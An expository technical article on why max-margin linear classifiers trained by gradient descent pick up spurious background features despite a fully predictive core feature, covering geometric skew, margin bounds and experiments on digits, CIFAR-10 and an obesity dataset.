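# Why max-margin classifiers use spurious features when a core feature fully predicts the label

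## Margins, minimum norm and the puzzle of the unneeded feature

In machine learning, a correlation between a property of the input and the label is spurious if it holds in the training data but may not hold where the model is later used. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example. A classifier is trained to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

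The story is a thought experiment, but it has a factual basis. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran cow photographs through a commercial image tagger. It labeled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow by the sea included water and beach and not cow. They also trained a classifier on wildlife pictures from motion-triggered cameras at ten locations. It mislabeled 19% of the animal pictures from those locations and 41% of those from new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal, which removed most of the scenery, lowered these error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double.

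The cow case is odd because a classifier doesn't need the background to predict the label. The animal's shape is a core feature, meaning that its relation to the label holds in every setting considered, and it is fully predictive, meaning that it determines the label without error. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in training but that correlation may change or reverse at test time. Cows on grass and camels on sand form the majority group of training pictures, where the background agrees with the label, while cows on sand and camels on grass form the minority group.

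The simplest model for studying the problem is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. The sign of the score is its prediction. The label y is +1 for cow and -1 for camel. The margin of a training point is y times the score, which is positive exactly when the classifier gets that point right. Data are linearly separable when some choice of weights gives every training point a positive margin. A fully predictive core feature that enters the score linearly guarantees this. Usually, though, many other weight vectors also separate the data, including some that use the background, and the training data alone do not determine which to prefer.

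The max-margin classifier is one particular choice among them, the solution of

minimize ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point i,

where ‖w‖, the Euclidean norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The name comes from geometry. A point with margin m lies at distance m/‖w‖ from the decision boundary, so if the smallest margin is 1, the closest point lies at distance 1/‖w‖. Making the norm small and pushing the boundary away from the nearest points are the same thing.

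A feature with larger values needs a smaller weight to produce the same margin, so it adds less to the norm, whatever the feature means. A feature that takes the values +1 and -1 needs a weight of 1 to produce a margin of 1, while a feature that takes the values +10 and -10 needs a weight of only 0.1. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) generalize this in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. After rescaling the data to have equal variance in every direction, they write the squared norm as a sum of squared weights, each divided by the original variance along its direction. The max-margin classifier therefore tends toward the directions in which the data vary most, whether those directions are core or spurious.

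### Why gradient descent ends at the largest margin

Nobody has to ask for the max-margin classifier to get it. The usual way to train a linear classifier is to minimize the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(-m)) for a point with margin m, by gradient descent, that is, by repeatedly moving the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the total loss fastest. Neither the norm nor the smallest margin appears in that loss. Yet Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that on any linearly separable dataset, from any starting point and with a small enough step size, the weights after t steps have the form

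w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the max-margin solution and the remainder ρ(t) grows at most like log log t. Dividing by the norm, w(t)/‖w(t)‖ converges to ŵ/‖ŵ‖. The length of the weight vector goes to infinity while its direction settles.

The weight vector grows in length during training because the logistic loss never reaches zero. Doubling any weights that classify every training point correctly doubles all the margins and lowers the loss without changing any prediction. No finite weight vector minimizes the loss, so gradient descent never converges to one.

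The direction of the weights settles because of the exponential in the loss. Once the margins are large, a point with margin m contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(-m). Suppose one point has margin 1 and another has margin 2, and the weights grow to five times their size without changing direction. The margins are now 5 and 10, and the nearer point contributes about 148 times as much. At twenty times the original size, the ratio is close to half a billion. The nearest points therefore come to supply almost the whole gradient, and the early weights become negligible by comparison. The weight vector ends up as a sum of those points alone, each multiplied by its label and a nonnegative coefficient, which is the condition that identifies the solution of the minimum-norm problem above. Convergence is slow because the error in direction shrinks only logarithmically with the number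 of steps.

A small dataset from the same paper illustrates the limit. Its nearest points are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) with label +1, and their mirror images (-0.5, -1.5) and (-1.5, -0.5) with label -1. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate needs a weight of 2 to give all four points a margin of at least 1, because one of them has a first coordinate of 0.5. Weights of 0.5 on each coordinate give all four a margin of exactly 1, with a norm of about 0.71 rather than 2. The max-margin classifier therefore uses both coordinates, even though either alone would separate the four points. Twelve further points lie farther out and don't affect the classifier.

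The theorem applies to gradient descent, and other optimizers can have different limits. It also assumes a classifier without an intercept, a constant added to the score. Giving every input an extra coordinate equal to 1 supplies an intercept, but the norm then includes it, whereas the standard max-margin problem leaves it out of the norm. Holstege and colleagues recall that logistic regression with an explicit penalty on the squared norm also approaches the max-margin direction as the penalty goes to zero.

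Researchers have mostly considered this bias beneficial. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, for 4,000 passes over the data. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, the weight norm they tracked doubled from 13.6 to 27.5, and the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. A little of that improvement came after the training error had nearly vanished. A wide margin also means that small disturbances of an input cannot change its predicted label. It is not obvious why a preference for wide margins should do harm.

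### Two older explanations

In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) divide earlier explanations of spurious correlations into two kinds. They argue that neither explains why a classifier would use the background to identify a cow when the animal's shape fully predicts the label.

On one account, the core feature only partly predicts the label, so a classifier must also use the spurious feature to be as accurate as possible. Suppose the core feature equals the label plus Gaussian noise of variance 4, and the spurious feature equals the label plus independent noise of variance 1. The sign of the core feature matches the label 69% of the time. The best rule for the training distribution adds the two features, each divided by its noise variance, and is right 87% of the time. Arjovsky and colleagues give a similar example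 for regression. A cause X₁ produces an outcome Y with noise of variance 10, and Y produces an effect X₂ with noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y puts a weight of 1/11 on the cause and 10/11 on the effect, although only the relation with the cause is stable. The simulation in Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, also fits this account. It has 100 core coordinates with noise of variance 100 and 100 spurious coordinates with noise of variance 1. Even pooled, the core coordinates identify the label only about 84% of the time.

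These examples hold only when the core feature is noisy. As the variance of that noise falls to zero, the core feature's weight in the best rule grows far larger than the other feature's, and the rule becomes the sign of the core feature. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. If the core feature determines the label, the background adds no information about the label once the core feature is known, so the most accurate predictor on the training distribution ignores the background. That predictor is also the most accurate at test time, so a learner that reached it would not be misled by a beach in the background.

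The other explanation is based on simplicity. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features each determine the label, but the boundaries differ in complexity. In one dataset, images from one class show a handwritten 0 above a car, and images from the other show a handwritten 1 above a truck. The trained networks used only the digit. Shuffling the digits across classes reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the vehicles had no effect.

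In the cow example, by contrast, the spurious feature is not fully predictive, since some cows stand on sand. That difference may not be decisive, because Shah and colleagues found that networks can rely on the simplest feature even when it is less accurate than the complex ones. But their account requires the spurious feature to be simpler than the core feature. If a straight boundary on the core feature already separates the classes, using the background cannot make the boundary simpler, and a linear classifier's boundary is always straight anyway.

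### Five conditions for an easy task

Nagarajan and colleagues therefore study tasks where none of the known reasons for using spurious features applies. They consider a family of data distributions, one for each setting the classifier might be used in, and define the core features as those used by the classifier with the smallest worst-case error across the family. They call a task easy to learn when it meets five conditions.

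1. The core features are fully predictive: that best classifier makes no errors in any setting. Shape always tells a cow from a camel.
2. The core features have the same distribution in every setting. The test pictures do not contain stranger cows than the training pictures did.
3. Given the label, core and spurious features are independent. Once we know that the animal is a camel, the color of the ground tells us nothing more about its shape.
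4. The spurious feature is a single number that takes only two values in training, +B and -B, like a background that is either green or yellow. B is the spurious scale. At test time the feature may take other values.
5. The input lists the core features and the spurious feature side by side, unmixed. A rotation of the whole input would do no harm, because gradient descent and the max-margin problem treat all rotations of the data alike.

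Each of the five conditions rules out a different and less basic way for a classifier to fail. Real photographs violate several of them, and Nagarajan and colleagues admit that condition 2 is particularly generous, since the mix of cows surely varies from place to place. But the conditions make the task easier, so if a classifier still relies on the spurious feature, the cause must be something that none of them removes.

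### The four-point dataset

The smallest task that meets all five conditions has one core feature, which equals the label, and one spurious feature. The spurious feature equals B times the label with probability p and -B times the label otherwise, where p is at least one half and less than 1. Every training picture falls on one of four points in the plane, regardless of the size of the training set. A classifier with weights w_core and w_sp and no intercept has the following margins.

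| Picture | Label | Core value | Spurious value | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass (majority) | +1 | +1 | +B | w_core + B·w_sp |
| Camel on sand (majority) | -1 | -1 | -B | w_core + B·w_sp |
| Cow on sand (minority) | +1 | +1 | -B | w_core - B·w_sp |
| Camel on grass (minority) | -1 | -1 | +B | w_core - B·w_sp |

Every margin must be at least 1. Whichever sign w_sp has, it adds B|w_sp| to the margin of one group and takes the same amount from the other, so the four constraints collapse into one:

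w_core ≥ 1 + B|w_sp|.

The squared norm is then at least (1 + B|w_sp|)² + w_sp². Both terms grow as w_sp moves away from zero, so the norm reaches its minimum of 1 at w_sp = 0 and w_core = 1. The max-margin classifier therefore uses only the shape and gives no weight to the background.

The probability p doesn't affect the classifier, because the constraints depend on which points occur in the training set, not how often. A correlation of 99.9% therefore leads to the same classifier as no correlation at all. Using the background doesn't reduce the norm even when B is large. With B = 10, a spurious weight of 0.1 raises the required core weight from 1 to 2 and doubles the norm.

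The classifier ignores the background here only because the training set includes the minority group. Without that group, the only constraint is w_core + B·w_sp ≥ 1, and the minimum-norm solution is w_core = 1/(1 + B²) and w_sp = B/(1 + B²). For B = 1 the classifier weights animal and background equally. For B = 10 it puts ten times as much weight on the background as on the animal, and the norm is about 0.1. Restoring a single cow on sand, even among a million pictures, returns the norm to 1 and the spurious weight to zero. The desert cow and the desert camel share a background, so adding their constraints cancels the spurious feature and leaves w_core ≥ 1. (An intercept would cancel as well, so allowing one does not change the answer.)

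Together with the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, this implies that a linear classifier trained by gradient descent for long enough should end up ignoring the background if the data has a fully predictive core feature and at least one exception to the spurious correlation.

In practice, classifiers use the spurious feature anyway. Two standard image benchmarks have roughly the structure of the cow example: CelebA, where the task is to tell blond from non-blond hair and hair color correlates with gender, and Waterbirds, where waterbirds appear mostly against water and landbirds mostly against land. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 95% on CelebA and 98% on Waterbirds, but only 45% and 71% on the worst group, meaning the combination of label and spurious feature with the lowest accuracy. Making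 models larger does not solve the problem on its own. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that match images with text, using pictures of cars where both the background and a nearby object can mislead. Across these models, the number of parameters had almost no correlation with accuracy on the worst group (0.05).

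An experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues makes it hard to blame these failures on the messiness of real images or the nonlinearity of neural networks. They split MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. As core features they used many random combinations of the pixels, with negative values set to zero, enough to make the classes linearly separable. They then added one spurious feature, equal to +B or -B and drawn independently of the digit's shape given the class. Finally, they fitted a max-margin classifier and tested it on digits for which the spurious feature always pointed to the wrong class.

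The number did not hurt test accuracy when it agreed with the label in half of the training data, but accuracy kept falling as that share rose toward 100%. At exactly 100% the four-point classifier would fail too, because there would be no minority group, but at any lower share it would make no mistakes. The first condition strictly requires some linear rule on the random pixel combinations to be perfect on unseen digits, and perhaps none is. That could explain a few errors at every level of correlation, but not why the errors increase as the correlation grows. The spurious feature has the same form in both tasks and the classifier is max-margin in both, so the difference has to lie in the core features, which are a single number of fixed size in the four-point task and a high-dimensional description of handwriting in the digit task.

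## Geometric skew: why a small minority group makes the spurious feature cheap

In the four-point dataset every cow has the same core value, so fitting a million cows on grass with the core feature takes no more weight than fitting one cow on sand. Handwritten digits vary more. Some 4s look like 9s, and 10,000 digits will include more of these hard cases than 100 will. The weights required on the core features therefore depend on how many pictures they have to fit, and Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the max-margin classifier's failure to that dependence.

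The required norm of a set of training points is the smallest weight norm that gives every point in the set a margin of at least 1 using only the core features. Let C_all, C_maj and C_min be the required norms of the whole training set, the majority group and the minority group. On the digit data, the required norm rises as the training set grows. The minority group is small, so C_min is well below C_all, and this gap is the geometric skew.

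A classifier can give every training point a margin of 1 by using only the core features. Its spurious weight is then zero, and its weight vector has norm C_all.

Alternatively, give the spurious feature a weight of 1/B. This adds 1 to the margin of every majority point, which is all those points need, and takes 1 from the margin of every minority point. The core features now have to give the minority group a margin of 2, which costs 2·C_min, and must merely avoid pushing any majority point to the wrong side. The norm of this mixed classifier is

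√(4·C_min² + 1/B²).

Let C_all be the norm needed to fit the whole training set without using the background. If B is large, the mixed classifier has a norm below C_all whenever the norm needed to fit the minority group is less than half of C_all. The max-margin classifier may be neither the mixed classifier nor the one that ignores the background, but it has the smallest norm of all the classifiers that fit the data. It must therefore use the background whenever the mixed classifier's norm is below C_all.

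The core features could fit every picture, but using them to fit all the pictures takes a larger norm than using them to fit only a few. This argument holds even if the background carries no information that the animal's shape lacks and is no simpler than the shape.

### A worked example with two features

Take a single core feature again, but let it vary between pictures. Call the core feature times the label the picture's core value, so that a larger core value means an easier picture. Suppose that B = 1, that the hardest majority picture has core value 0.1, and that all the minority pictures have core value 1. The constraints that matter are

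0.1·w_core + w_sp ≥ 1 (hardest majority picture)

w_core - w_sp ≥ 1 (minority pictures).

With no spurious weight, the hardest majority picture requires w_core = 10, while the minority pictures alone would require only w_core = 1. When both features are available, the two constraints hold with equality at w_core = 2/1.1 ≈ 1.82 and w_sp = 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.82. Moving away from that corner along either constraint lengthens the weight vector, so this is the max-margin classifier. Its norm is about 2, a fifth of the norm required with the core feature alone.

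A new cow on sand with core value 0.1, the same as the hardest cow on grass, scores 0.18 - 0.82 = -0.64, so this classifier labels it a camel. The core-only classifier would give it a margin of 1.

The same calculation works for other core values. If the hardest majority picture has core value a and the hardest minority picture has a larger core value b, the solution is

w_core = 2/(a + b) and B·w_sp = (b - a)/(b + a).

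B·w_sp is more informative than w_sp alone because the background adds this amount to each majority margin and subtracts it from each minority margin. Changing a picture's background from the usual one to the unusual one lowers its margin by 2B·w_sp. The classifier misclassifies new minority pictures whose core value is below (b - a)/2, which is 0.45 in the example.

These formulas hold only when the spurious scale B is large enough, which in the example means above about 0.21. Below that threshold, the minority constraint has slack, and training on the majority pictures alone would give the same solution.

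| B | Core weight | Spurious weight | B × spurious weight | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.99 |
| 0.1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 7.07 |
| 0.01 | 9.90 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.95 |

Raising B from 1 to 10 changes little, because the background already needed only a small weight. At B = 0.01, the background would need a weight of 100 to produce a margin of 1 on its own, so the classifier almost ignores it. How large spurious features are in real data is an empirical question, but Holstege and colleagues argue, based on earlier work, that they tend to lie along the directions in which the data vary most.

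### Bounds on the spurious weight

With many core features there is no closed formula, but Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds that hold for every task meeting their five conditions. The classifier may have an intercept. Let r = C_min/C_all be the ratio of the minority group's norm cost to the total, and let c = 1/(2B·C_all). Then

1 - 2√(r² + c²) ≤ B·w_sp ≤ 1/r - 1.

The lower bound needs a slightly stricter version of C_min, in which the core features must give the minority group a margin of 1 without misclassifying any majority point. The two versions were nearly equal on the image data and are identical in the worked example. The upper bound assumes that C_min is no larger than the corresponding value for the majority group.

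The printed theorem has r rather than r² under the root. The proof yields r², which is tighter because r is less than 1.

The lower bound follows from squeezing the norm of the max-margin classifier between two values. The mixed classifier described above fits all the data, so the max-margin classifier can't be longer than it:

‖w‖ ≤ √(4·C_min² + 1/B²).

For the other side, suppose that B|w_sp| is less than 1. (If it is 1 or more, it already exceeds the lower bound.) The background can add at most B|w_sp| to any margin, so the core part of the classifier must supply at least 1 - B|w_sp| on every training point. Supplying a margin of 1 everywhere costs C_all, and supplying a fraction of that margin costs the same fraction of C_all. Hence

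‖w‖ ≥ (1 - B|w_sp|)·C_all.

Putting the two inequalities together and dividing by C_all gives 1 - B|w_sp| ≤ √(4r² + 1/(B·C_all)²), which rearranges to the lower bound.

The argument so far covers only the size of the spurious weight, not its sign. A negative weight would mean that the classifier associates grass with camels. To rule this out, Nagarajan and colleagues repeat the second step on the majority group alone. This adds a condition, roughly that fitting the majority requires at least twice the weight norm that fitting the minority does.

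A convexity argument avoids the extra condition. Suppose the max-margin classifier had a zero or negative spurious weight. The mixed classifier has a positive one, so some weighted average of the two has a spurious weight of exactly zero. That average still fits the data, and its norm is at most that of the mixed classifier. But any classifier that fits the data with zero spurious weight has a norm of at least C_all. This is a contradiction whenever the mixed classifier's norm is less than C_all, which is exactly when the lower bound is positive.

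The upper bound is easier to prove. As in the four-point dataset, the background lowers one group's margins by B|w_sp|, so the core part must give that group a margin of 1 + B|w_sp|. This requires a norm of at least (1 + B|w_sp|)·C_min, even if that group is the one that needs the smaller norm. The whole classifier's norm is at most C_all, because the core-only classifier also fits the data. Therefore (1 + B|w_sp|)·C_min ≤ C_all, and dividing by C_min gives the result. The full theorem also includes the bound |w_sp| ≤ C_all, which holds because no single weight is larger than the norm.

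In the worked example, C_all = 10 and C_min = 1, so r = 0.1 and c = 0.05. The mixed classifier has weights 2 and 1 and norm 2.24. The lower bound is 1 - 2√(0.01 + 0.0025) ≈ 0.78, close to the true value of 0.82. With the ratio unsquared, as printed, it would be 0.36. The upper bound is 9, which is far too loose, mostly because it comes from comparing the max-margin classifier with the core-only one. Comparing the max-margin classifier with the mixed one instead lowers the bound to 1.24. Nagarajan and colleagues say they left out such improvements to keep the proof simple.

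When B is very large, the constant c disappears and the bounds depend only on r. The table compares them with the exact solution for a single core feature.

| r | Exact B·w_sp | Lower bound from the proof | Lower bound as printed | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
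| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lower bound guarantees heavy reliance on the background when r is small, and the upper bound guarantees almost none when r is near 1. Around r = 0.5, the bounds don't determine how much the classifier relies on the background. They are still enough to explain the pattern in the digit experiment. As the correlation in the training set strengthens, the minority group shrinks, the norm needed to fit it falls toward zero, and B·w_sp must approach 1. Changing the background then lowers margins by about 2, so a training point with a margin of 1 ends up at about -1.

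The constant c is small when B·C_all is large. The condition compares 1/B, the spurious weight that produces a margin of 1, with C_all, the norm that the core features would need for the same margin. If B is tiny, the data effectively contain no spurious feature. If C_all is tiny, the core features need so little norm that using other features can barely reduce it. The lower bound is positive only if B·C_all exceeds 1, but the true weight doesn't drop to zero at that threshold. In the example with B = 0.1, the product is exactly 1 and the bound gives no information, yet B·w_sp is 0.5.

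Nagarajan and colleagues also apply the theorem to a task with many weak spurious features. Suppose an image has 10,000 background details, each either +1 or -1, and each independently agrees with the label slightly more than 60% of the time. Each detail has a large minority group, but the sign of their sum almost certainly matches the label on every one of 10,000 training images, so the sum has no minority group and r is zero. If the core feature is a single number equal to the label, the spurious weights together have a norm at least ten times the core weight. This task violates the condition that the spurious feature be a single two-valued number, but the geometry is the same.

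### An effect of finite samples

When r = 1, the upper bound is zero, as in the four-point dataset. The worked example also has r = 1 if the minority group gains one picture with core value 0.1. The constraints now include both 0.1·w_core + w_sp ≥ 1 and 0.1·w_core - w_sp ≥ 1. Adding them gives w_core ≥ 10, so the smallest-norm solution is w_core = 10 and w_sp = 0, and the classifier ignores the background.

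Such exceptions exist in an easy task because, by condition 3, cows on sand are no easier to recognize than cows on grass, but the training set may not include any. Suppose that 1% of all animals are hard to recognize, with core value 0.1, and the rest have core value 1. Among 1,000 majority pictures there will almost certainly be a hard one, but 10 minority pictures will all be easy with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. In that case, the classifier learns a weight of 1.82 for the core feature and 0.82 for the background. With 100,000 majority and 1,000 minority pictures, the correlation between background and label is the same, but the chance that the minority group contains no hard picture is only about 1 in 23,000.

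The skew can also fade gradually as both groups grow. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) uses a toy model in which the core value is uniform between a smallest value and a largest one. If these are 0.1 and 1, the hardest of n pictures has an average core value of 0.1 + 0.9/(n + 1). With 10 minority and 1,000 majority pictures, the hardest core values are around 0.18 and 0.10, which gives B·w_sp ≈ 0.29 when B = 1. Making both groups ten times larger lowers B·w_sp to about 0.04, and another tenfold increase lowers it to about 0.004.

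More data removes the skew in both of these models because the core values stay at least 0.1 away from the decision boundary. The norm a core-only classifier needs therefore never exceeds 10, and it approaches 10 for both groups as they grow. In general, if some core-only classifier of norm 1 gives every possible picture a margin of at least γ, then no training set requires a norm above 1/γ. A fully predictive core feature doesn't guarantee such a margin, since pictures may come arbitrarily close to the boundary without crossing it.

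### Why the norm cost grows

Adding a training point adds a constraint, so the minimum norm needed to satisfy all the constraints can't go down. How fast it rises, and whether it levels off, depends on the data. Nagarajan and colleagues treat the growth as an observed fact. They remark in a footnote that larger samples probably include rarer and harder examples, and leave the explanation to others.

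*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) developed that idea with extreme value theory, which studies the largest and smallest values in a sample. The max-margin boundary lies midway between the convex hulls of the two classes, which are the smallest convex regions containing each class. Only the outermost points shape a hull, so the tails of the distribution determine where the boundary lies. The largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution grows like √(2 log n), averaging about 2.5 for 100 draws and 3.9 for 10,000. By contrast, the largest of n draws from a uniform distribution quickly approaches the distribution's upper limit.

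In this model, the four combinations of class and background are round clusters of the same shape, so both features are noisy. The class shifts a cluster's center by μ in the core direction, and the background shifts it by ψ in the spurious direction. Let R_maj and R_min be the largest distances from the center to a sampled point in a majority and a minority cluster, respectively.

Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that if R_maj - R_min exceeds 2ψ by a small allowance, the max-margin classifier converges to the one it would be without the minority group. The centers of the cow-on-grass and cow-on-sand clusters are 2ψ apart, so if the majority cluster reaches 2ψ farther than the minority cluster, it encloses it. The minority examples are then far from the edge of their class and don't affect the boundary. If instead (R_maj - R_min)/(2ψ) tends to zero, as it does for uniform clusters, the classifier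 converges to one that uses only the core feature.

Treating the clusters as discs also gives the tilt between these extremes. The boundary tilts away from the core-only orientation by an angle whose sine is (R_maj - R_min)/(2ψ), capped at its value without a minority group. With 10,000 majority points and 100 minority points per normal cluster, the difference in reach, R_maj - R_min, is about 1.34. For μ = 5 and ψ = 5, the sine is 0.13, compared with 0.71 without the minority. For μ = 5 and ψ = 1, it is 0.20, the same as without the minority, even though the difference in reach is well below 2ψ. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient but stronger than necessary.

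Chaudhuri and colleagues present this as filling a gap in the earlier theorem, which doesn't specify which distributions make its lower bound positive. But normal clusters overlap, so the core feature isn't strictly fully predictive, and the class centers have to move apart as the sample grows to keep the training data separable. In one of their normal examples, the minority count is the fourth root of the majority count, such as 10 against 10,000, and the theorem covers spurious weights only up to about a fifth of the core weight. Still, they find long tails in the features of a real image dataset, and the theory explains why it helps to discard majority images until the groups are the same size.

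Hard examples can be rare even when the core feature determines the label and the classes don't overlap. Suppose the core value lies between 0 and 1 and the share of pictures with a core value below h is h², so pictures become scarce toward the boundary. The hardest of n pictures then has a core value of roughly 1/√n, and the weight norm needed to classify all n with the core feature alone grows like √n. If the minority group is 1% of the size of the majority group, r is about 0.1, as in the worked example. Collecting more pictures in the same proportions does not change r or B·w_sp.

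A spurious weight does not necessarily cause many errors. With a single core feature, the classifier errs only on minority pictures with core values below (b - a)/2. Every minority picture in the training set had a core value of at least b, so if there were 100 of them, pictures below (b - a)/2 are unlikely to make up more than about 3% of the minority population. In the square-root model, the core weight grows without limit while B·w_sp stays at 0.82, so the background matters less and less for a typical picture. The theorem measures the spurious weight against a margin of 1, the margin of the hardest training points, so whether a weight of that size causes many errors depends on how many new pictures have margins that small.

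In high dimensions, a large share of the training points can be support vectors, the points that determine the classifier. *Universality of max-margin classifiers* (2023) studies the regime in which the number of features grows in proportion to the number of training points. In this regime, a fixed fraction of the training set are support vectors, which sit at a margin of 1. The weights fit these points partly through details specific to each one, which don't help classify new images.

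Liang and Recht (2021), in *Interpolating Classifiers Make Few Mistakes*, give an exact account of what each additional point costs under a closely related rule. They study the classifier of smallest norm whose score equals the label, +1 or -1, on every training point. When a new point arrives, the squared norm goes up by

(label - previous score)²/s²,

where s is the distance from the new point to the span of the earlier ones, meaning the set of all their linear combinations. To correct the score on the new point without disturbing the scores on earlier points, the weights can move only in the direction perpendicular to all of those points. The size of the error determines how far the score has to move, and s determines how much weight that takes. If the label is +1 and s = 1, a point that already scores 0.8 adds 0.04 to the squared norm, while one that scores -1 adds 4. If s is only 0.1,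 the same wrongly classified point adds 400.

A point therefore adds more to the norm when the fit to the earlier points predicts its label badly, or when it is almost a combination of those points. The formula also applies to margins, with a caveat. The minimum-norm classifier whose scores equal the labels gives every training point a margin of 1, so its norm is at least as large as the max-margin norm. The two norms are equal when every training point is a support vector. Otherwise they can differ, since a new point that already has a margin above 1 adds nothing to the max-margin norm.

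The norm needed to fit the training points can stay bounded as their number grows, even in high dimension. Liang and Recht consider normally distributed clusters with noise spread evenly over more dimensions than there are training points. If there are twice as many dimensions as points and the class centers lie at distance 1 from the origin, the squared norm is at most 2 in the limit of large samples. The norm may rise quickly when the data vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes s small. Liang and Recht also bound the expected squared norm by the sum of two terms. The first is the squared norm of an ideal rule whose output at each point is the probability of label +1 minus that of label -1. The second is the total ambiguity of the labels, which is zero when a core feature fully predicts them. In that case, if the norm grows without limit, no rule of finite norm outputs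 the correct +1 or -1 everywhere. A norm that rises over the sample sizes in an experiment could still level off at larger ones, but the theorem requires only a skew at the actual group sizes.

At the opposite extreme, the pictures have so little in common that the classifier must memorize each one through its own details. If the pictures are nearly perpendicular to each other, the squared norms needed to memorize them roughly add up. Sagawa and colleagues use this in their proofs, where they construct a classifier with no core weight that fits the majority with the spurious feature and memorizes the minority through noise coordinates. Its squared norm therefore contains a term proportional to the number of minority points. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) similarly derives a roughly fixed increase in squared norm for each memorized point. If fitting the core features consisted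 entirely of this kind of memorization, r would be the square root of the minority group's share of the training set. A share of 1% would give r = 0.1, and a share of 10% would give r ≈ 0.32, enough for a lower bound of about 0.37. Real core features presumably fall between this extreme and a pattern that all pictures share.

Mislabeled or noisy examples increase the norm needed to fit the data further, because no general pattern fits them. Two results concern kernel methods, which are linear predictors on a large fixed set of features computed from the input. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) shows that, with a fixed bounded kernel and constant noise, fitting n training points requires a norm of order at least √n. For Gaussian kernels, whose features are very smooth, *To understand deep learning we need to understand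 kernel learning* (2018) proves that the norm grows nearly exponentially with n whenever even the best possible classifier makes some errors. Such noise may well add to the skew in real datasets, but it can't be the whole explanation, because an easy task has no such noise and the square-root model above produces a lasting skew with perfectly clean labels.

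## Geometric skew measured on images and tabular data

Geometric skew depends on the empirical premise that fitting more real examples with the core features alone takes a larger weight norm. In 2020, Nagarajan and colleagues tested this premise and its consequences on images and a table of survey answers.

The digit task used 50,000 core features, produced by multiplying the 784 pixels of each image by a random matrix. The spurious feature was +100 or -100, so its magnitude was about a tenth of the length of a typical core feature vector. The lower bound requires B·C_all to exceed 1. With B = 100, this means the best core-only boundary must pass within 100 units of the nearest training digit.

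Like the digit classifier, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 lost accuracy when the correlation was reversed. Nagarajan and colleagues used only the first two CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes and automobiles. When they put five classes on each side, as with the digits, the random features gave poor accuracy even on ordinary test images.

On both datasets, the norm of the core-only max-margin classifier rose with the number of training images. This confirms the premise for these features but doesn't explain why it holds. The training sets had at most 6,400 images, so a linear classifier with 50,000 features could fit almost any labeling of them. The norm might rise because larger samples contain harder digits, or because the classifier memorizes the images one by one. Repeating the measurement on the same images with shuffled labels would help distinguish these explanations. With so many features,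 a perfect fit to the training digits also isn't evidence that the core features fully predict the label.

### Public transport and obesity

The clearest case comes from a small dataset on obesity in Colombia, Peru and Mexico, with 16 features such as height, weight, gender and habits. Nagarajan and colleagues put the three lowest levels of obesity in one class and the three highest in the other, and dropped the people in between. That left 1,892 people, of whom they kept 729 for testing. They replaced the preferred mode of transport with five yes-or-no columns and scaled each of the resulting 20 columns to between -1 and 1.

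The max-margin linear classifier trained on the remaining 1,163 people classified everyone in the test set correctly. It has only 20 weights, too few to memorize the training set, so this task does seem to have core features that fully predict the label and enter linearly.

The spurious feature was the public transport column. In the original data, its sign matched the label for about 47% of people, so it was nearly useless for prediction, and its weight was 0.008 of the weight norm. Nagarajan and colleagues then drew a biased training set in which the column matched the label for 581 people and did not match it for 10. The column's share of the weight norm rose to 0.12. Accuracy was 99.5% on test people whose column matched the label and 57.2% on the rest. The norm needed to fit the data without the column again rose with the size of the training set.

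The biased training set was also about half the size of the original, but that is unlikely to be the main cause, because the classifier remained almost perfect on people who fit the pattern.

A spurious share of 0.12 can produce a gap of 42 points because its effect depends on how the spurious weight compares with the rest of the score. The spurious column takes 0.12‖w‖ off the margin of anyone who breaks the pattern. So for the 43% of these people whom the classifier gets wrong, all the other columns together must contribute less than 0.12‖w‖ toward the correct label. Many people evidently lie close enough to the boundary for a small change in score to move them across it.

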